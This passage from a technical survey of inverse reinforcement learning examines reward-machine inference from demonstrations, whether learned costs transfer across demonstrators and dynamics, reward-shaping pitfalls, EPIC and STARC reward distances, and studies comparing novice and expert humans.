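The learner has to estimate action probabilities from a finite number of demonstrations, so Shehab and colleagues separate two histories only if their estimated probabilities differ by more than chance would explain. With four actions, an allowed error probability of 0.001 and equal numbers of visits, establishing a total difference of 0.5 between the two sets of action probabilities takes about 330 visits after each history. Establishing a difference of 0.1 takes about 8,200. Histories that are too rare to pass this test add no states, so a cautious learner tends to find a machine that is too small. False differences tend to make the machine too large, and may leave no machine within the size limit that satisfies all the constraints.

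This happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach three coloured targets in order. A million demonstrations produced 1,472 pairs of histories that appeared to differ, but 1.9% of the pairs were wrong, and no machine could satisfy them all. When Shehab and colleagues used a solver that can break some constraints, they found the same two candidate machines as when they removed the wrong pairs by hand. Allowing some broken constraints thus kept a few statistical errors from enlarging the machine.

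They also analysed 200 recorded paths of thirsty mice in a maze. With a limit of two states, they found a single machine, in which the mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home. This agrees with earlier descriptions of the mice, but with that limit they could not have found a more complicated explanation.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows the atomic propositions, so the learner must also work out which places count as the same. The same length of history is still sufficient, but the search becomes much harder. For the patrol task, histories of length 9 produced 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, and these took up about 25 gigabytes. In a more selective version, the learner asks how the demonstrator would act after two histories on which the remaining candidate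 machines disagree most evenly. This version considered histories of up to length 13 but stored only 292,000 pairs, and with its larger sample of candidates it recovered the correct solution in 96.6% of 30 trials.

Both papers assume that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the place and the state of the true reward machine. Random slips fit this assumption if they too depend only on those two things. But if someone walks more carefully after once trying the locked door, their behaviour depends on an event that makes no difference to the task, and the learner adds a state to record it. Neither paper guarantees that the method finds the true machine when demonstrators have such habits, and the 2026 paper leaves robustness to finite data as an open question.

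## Whether a learned cost transfers between demonstrations of different quality

Wang and Atanasov conclude that the costs WFA-IRL learns generalise well to new environments and to demonstrations of different optimality levels. This kind of transfer can mean at least four things.

1. Planning: an agent that minimises a cost learned from poor demonstrations behaves well.
2. Ranking: the cost puts better demonstrations, which the learner has never seen, ahead of worse ones.
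3. A shared cost: one cost explains both good and poor demonstrators, who differ only in their rationality parameter β.
4. New dynamics: the cost still leads to good behaviour when actions have different effects.

A learned cost can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the per-step cost ranked the three waiting attempts correctly but favoured the shortcut.

### A crossed experiment

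A crossed experiment would decide the first three claims. The experimenter collects demonstrations at several levels of quality, learns a separate cost from each level, and tests every cost on held-out demonstrations from every level. Three measurements are needed:

- the true return of an agent that always takes the action the learned cost rates best
- the share of pairs, each with a better and a worse demonstration, that the cost puts in the right order
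- the likelihood of the held-out demonstrations when the learner keeps the cost fixed and refits only β, compared with the likelihood under a cost learned from that same level.

Suppose the task is a single choice between three actions with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The experts have β = 4 and take the best action 87% of the time. The table shows three possible groups of novices. In each case, the learner has enough data to recover the reward that the novices act on, apart from its scale, and then tests this reward on the experts. The last column gives the average log-likelihood of an expert's choice, which is −0.44 under the experts' own reward and −1.10 under random guessing.

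| Novices | Rewards they act on | Their β | True reward of the resulting plan | Does the learned reward rank experts above novices? | Log-likelihood of the experts' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | −0.44 |
| Overrate the second action | 1, 0.9, 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | −0.59 |
| Prefer the second action | 0.5, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | No | −1.09 |

The first group supports all three claims and the last group supports none. Planning and ranking both succeed with the second group, but no single cost explains the two groups. An experiment that reported only returns would miss this difference, which could matter later. For example, if a new penalty of 0.2 applied to the first action, it would still be the best choice, but an agent using the second group's reward would switch to the second action.

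### What the WFA-IRL results establish

Wang and Atanasov trained one agent on optimal demonstrations and another on noisy ones, and compared each only with its own demonstrator. They did not test either learned cost on the other set of demonstrations. The results show that each agent roughly matched its demonstrator on new maps, which is a weaker claim than any of the first three.

The noisy results are also hard to interpret because the paper does not state which temperature the agent used at test time. In the first task, the agent's return was 0.010 below the noisy demonstrator's and 0.090 below the best possible. The paper uses the same temperature parameter in its formula for the agent's policy and its model of the demonstrator. If the agent kept the demonstrator's temperature of 0.5, its return would have been about the same as the demonstrator's even with the true cost, so errors in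 the learned cost account for only the 0.010 gap. If the agent always took the action it rated best, those errors account for the 0.090 gap. The agent trained on optimal demonstrations cannot have used its demonstrator's temperature of 0 during training, because the training formula divides by the temperature.

WFA-IRL learned a different automaton from each set of demonstrations, so a crossed test would need to separate the cost from the automaton. It would pair each of the two costs with each of the two automata and run all four agents at the same temperature. These tasks would still be an easy test of the cost. The true cost is 1 for every feasible move, so an agent with the right automaton plans perfectly with any constant positive cost. Both demonstrators minimised the true cost, so the third claim is true of the data by design. It is still unknown whether the learner recovers the same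 cost from both sets.

### Why a cost that fits can fail elsewhere

One cause is reward shaping, which also caused the trouble with wrong discount factors. If Φ assigns a number to every state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves behaviour unchanged, because over a whole run the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

This cancellation works under any dynamics if the reward depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. But many learners, including WFA-IRL, estimate a number for each state and action only. The shaped reward is then

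r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

which has the transition probabilities P of the original environment built into it. In an environment with probabilities P′, an unwanted bonus or penalty remains:

γ Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)) Φ(s′).

In the corridor, let Φ be 5 on the key cell and 0 elsewhere. Moving left from the start cell then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and moving right from the key cell earns −5. Discounted by one step, the −5 becomes −4.5, so the two cancel and the key route still has a return of 0.729. Now suppose the left button works only half the time on the start cell. Each press still earns 4.5, even if the agent doesn't move. Returning to the key cell takes two presses on average, so an agent trained on this reward fetches the key and then shuttles between the two cells forever. From the start cell with the key, shuttling is worth about 15.5, against 0.9 for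 going on to the goal, and no demonstration in the original corridor could have revealed this problem.

Another cause is that the learned cost includes the demonstrators' errors. The novices who prefer the second action are one example. Another is a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. A method that scores actions may learn from these demonstrations that diagonal movements are undesirable, and a robot without the joystick would then still avoid them.

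Poor demonstrators may also never reach the states where good ones spend their time. If every novice in the corridor gives up in the doorway, the data contain nothing about the goal cell. The learner then assigns a reward there based on its prior assumptions or on how its neural network extrapolates, and that guess determines how it ranks an expert who reaches the goal. Several demonstrators can cover states that others miss, as on Kim and colleagues' portal grid, but only if at least one of them visits each important state.

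### Distances between rewards

Comparing two learned rewards directly can help find such problems, but subtracting one from the other would be misleading because equivalent rewards can differ in scale and shaping. EPIC and STARC distances remove these differences before comparing the rewards.

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

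where the expectation draws the states S and S′ and the action A from fixed distributions. Adding any shaping term to R leaves C unchanged. If ρ is the correlation between the two resulting functions, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the three groups of novices, with every action weighted equally, the distances from the experts' reward are 0, 0.21 and 0.50.

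STARC (standardised reward comparison) uses the dynamics of a particular environment. One version replaces each reward by

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from s under a fixed policy, such as random behaviour. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are. Skalse and Abate's distance belongs to this family, so 0 again means that the two rewards rank all policies in that environment in the same order.

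In the original corridor, the STARC distance between the goal reward and its shaped version is 0 because both lead to the same behaviour. With the sticky button, the distance is positive. EPIC does not use the dynamics and gives a positive distance in both cases, because the shaped reward ignores where the agent ends up. EPIC can therefore detect differences that would cause problems in other environments, but it can also count differences that never matter in the current one.

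Neither distance requires the true reward, so an experimenter can use them to compare costs learned from real novices and experts. A small distance shows that the two costs agree, but both may still be wrong if the two groups share a mistake.

### Robots that outperform a restricted demonstrator

The clearest practical success with the first claim involves demonstrators who know what to do but cannot do it well through the controls they have. Li, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, taught a robot arm to pick up and place an object using demonstrations from a joystick that controlled one axis at a time. The robot finished in 11 seconds, ten times faster than with behavioural cloning. (Another version of Li and colleagues' paper gives 12 seconds against 100, a little over eight times faster.)

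Their method, LfCD-GRIP, ignores the demonstrator's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. For a demonstration with T steps, the target for the state at step t is

f(sₜ) = δ^(T − t),

where δ is between 0 and 1, so the value rises towards 1 at the goal. The reward for moving from s to s′ is f(s′) − f(s). This looks like a shaping term, but the factor γ is missing. Writing it as

f(s′) − f(s) = [γf(s′) − f(s)] + (1 − γ)f(s′)

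shows what the agent is really pursuing. The part in brackets is shaping and has no effect on behaviour, so in effect the agent earns (1 − γ)f(s′), a payment for being near the goal. It earns more by getting there sooner, even if the demonstrator was slow. Without discounting, every route from the same start to the goal would have the same total.

An earlier method with the same reward pushes f towards 0 in every state the agent visits during training, which discourages the agent from exploring a shortcut through unfamiliar states. LfCD-GRIP fills in these values as follows.

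1. Train f on the demonstrations.
2. Let the agent practise, and evaluate f several times at each state with different parts of the network randomly switched off. If the results vary no more than they do on the demonstrator's states, treat the value as reliable.
3. If an agent's path connects two reliable states, give the states between them intermediate values. Values elsewhere stay near 0.
4. Retrain f and the agent's policy, and repeat. Early in training, the method often sets the intermediate values to 0 as a precaution and gradually stops doing so.

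Suppose a three-step shortcut connects a state 8 steps from the goal in the demonstration to one 2 steps from the goal. The method spaces the exponents of δ evenly along the shortcut, as 8, 6, 4 and 2. With δ = 0.95, the values are 0.66, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.90, so each step counts as progress.

In a grid world where the demonstrator could not move diagonally, only LfCD-GRIP found the diagonal shortcut. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration range, LfCD-GRIP succeeded every time and took 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for the earlier method. GAIL succeeded 69% of the time and behavioural cloning 12%. A version of GAIL that ignores actions always used accelerations unavailable to the demonstrator but succeeded only 51% of the time, so going beyond the demonstrator's actions is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues also report that SSRR, which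 ranks demonstrations by added noise, failed to learn a successful policy from restricted demonstrations in an object-pushing task.

These experiments do not test whether a finished reward transfers, because LfCD-GRIP keeps changing its reward while the agent practises. The method also assumes that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and that any shorter route there is acceptable. Chou and colleagues assume the opposite and treat a detour as evidence of a rule. If the demonstrator goes around a fragile object, LfCD-GRIP may reward the agent for cutting straight through, since the path connects two familiar states. Someone therefore has to know whether the interface or the task caused the detour.

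### Learning rewards that survive new dynamics

Demonstrations under suitably different dynamics can remove the ambiguity in the reward that is due to shaping. With the sticky button, for example, an expert fetches the key and goes straight to the goal, which rules out the reward that favours shuttling. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments a learner should choose when each demonstration is hard to obtain.

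Their reward is a weighted sum of known features. An environment is informative about a combination of weights if changing that combination would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. For a single choice between two actions, the measure of information about their difference in reward is

β × p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the expert takes the better action. At β = 3, this is 0.14 if the expert takes it 95% of the time and 0.75 if the expert is undecided. Shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged in an environment has a value of zero there, so no amount of data from that environment can detect it.

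The learner first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most information relative to what it already has. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, and apart from logarithmic factors, the loss in a new environment is at most on the order of

(d_* × d_U) / (n × m) + bias.

Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the available environments can reveal, and d_* is a related measure that also accounts for noise. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The bias comes from combinations that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones, so only a better choice of environments can reduce it.

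Villin and colleagues tested this in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten training environments differ to a similar degree. In the second, some are near-duplicates and others are unusual.

| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
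|---|---|---|
| Choosing informative environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Choosing them after a first phase of taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Selection helps most when the environments differ unevenly. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, the reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than copying the expert's actions. Learning a reward helped here only when the demonstrations came from several environments, even though it is supposed to help with this kind of change.

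In a second test with 100 mazes, choosing informative mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which reveals that all reachable cells are equally rewarding.

Villin and colleagues can infer from random movement that cells have similar rewards only because they assume a single expert who follows the Boltzmann model with a known temperature. A demonstrator with inverse temperature β = 0 would also move at random, even if the cells had very different rewards. The paper extends its guarantees to experts who depart from the assumed model, but adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, so the guarantees are weaker for worse demonstrators. Its experiments used only experts who fit the model.

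It is also uncertain whether people keep the same cost when the dynamics change. In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, researchers fitted a cost to each person's movements in a simple task and used it to predict that person's behaviour once the task included a "cliff" and random disturbances. People's movements changed in the direction the costs predicted, but often differed from the predictions in other respects. The study could neither confirm nor rule out that each person had kept one cost throughout, partly because the commonly used quadratic penalty was too crude to decide the question.

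### Novices and experts

One can test whether novices and experts share a cost by comparing how well two models predict new behaviour. The first model fits a single cost to both groups with a separate β for each, and the second fits a separate cost to each group. The studies described here do not make this comparison, but each provides some related evidence.

Muelling and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing the second claim. They recorded seven people playing against the same skilled opponent. Only one of the seven, whom they called the expert, won the competitive game. They learned a reward that separated the expert's strokes from those of the other players, using features such as where the ball bounced and how far it landed from the opponent's racket. They then used this reward to score a player they had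 left out of the training data. The table shows the results for one of their three methods, excluding the reward for winning or losing a rally. The opponent scored 33 points in each of these games.

| Player | Points won | Average reward below the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled 1 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Naive 2 | 17 | 0.07 |
| Naive 5 | 17 | 0.71 |
| Naive 1 | 13 | 1.16 |
| Naive 3 | 10 | 1.24 |
| Naive 4 | 5 | 0.86 |

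The reward puts 11 of the 14 pairs of players with different scores in the right order. This is good evidence that a reward learned partly from an expert can rank weaker players it has not seen. The experiment did not test the harder direction, learning from weak players alone and then recognising the expert as better.

The exceptions suggest that skill has more than one part. Naive 2 scored almost as high as the expert, and Muelling and colleagues propose either that this player chose similar strokes but executed them inaccurately or that the features missed something important. Under the first explanation, Naive 2 shares the expert's reward and differs only in execution. Skilled 1 executed strokes well but seems to have chosen them less effectively in a game that made spin difficult, and may pursue a different strategy. The expert's own strokes also scored 0.50 lower in a cooperative game,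 more than the gap between the expert and Skilled 1, so a lower score can reflect a different aim rather than less skill.

In *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination*, Yao and Billard (2020) found different costs for novice and expert watchmakers in the right arm, which held the tweezers, but no significant difference in the left. Ten first-year students and five watchmakers with more experience inserted a tiny spring into a watch. Yao and Billard assumed that each person chose an arm posture by balancing freedom of movement, the ability to apply force in the required direction, and comfort. For each person, they searched for the weights on these three goals that made the best posture closest to the recorded one.

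| Consideration | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of movement | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| Force in the required direction | 34.9% | 14.1% |
| Comfort | 25.8% | 46.5% |

Despite the lower weight on force, the experts' right arms were better placed to apply it than the novices' were, partly because the experts had turned the watch to suit the arm. The required direction of force was about 30 degrees from the arm's strongest direction for experts and 70 degrees for novices.

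Yao and Billard interpret the different weights as a change in what the nervous system optimises as people learn. Their model has no rationality parameter, so any imprecision in a novice's posture has to be fitted by the weights. Three weights that sum to 100% would average about 33% each if they varied at random, and the novices' averages are not far from that. At least part of the difference could therefore arise from novices being noisier while sharing the same cost.

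Byeon, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Assisting Novices to Emulate Experts*, assume that novices minimise a different cost from experts. They learned a cost from one expert landing a simulated quadrotor, then adjusted the controls for each novice until the novice's flights did better under the expert's cost. The five novices who received this help made more safe landings over the experiment, while five others improved little. This shows that the expert's cost is useful for helping novices, but not that novices have a different one, because the adjustment damped the aircraft's movements, which would also help someone who shares the expert's aim but has an unsteady hand.

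Differences between learned costs do not always reflect differences in skill. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most drivers' learned rewards favoured keeping a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, but drivers differed in how they valued speed, comfort and the effect on other traffic. The study did not group drivers by experience. Two equally competent drivers may prefer different driving styles, so a crossed test on the road should include several drivers at each skill level.

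Experts and novices can also differ in only one part of a movement. *Fine Wrist Control as a Marker of Surgical Teleoperation Expertise* (2026) found that expert operators of a surgical robot moved their shoulders and elbows much as novices did, but controlled their wrists far better in difficult movements. The study did not infer costs. A shared cost could fit this pattern if novices were noisier only in the wrist, but a model with a single β for the whole arm could not represent that and might attribute the difference to the cost instead.
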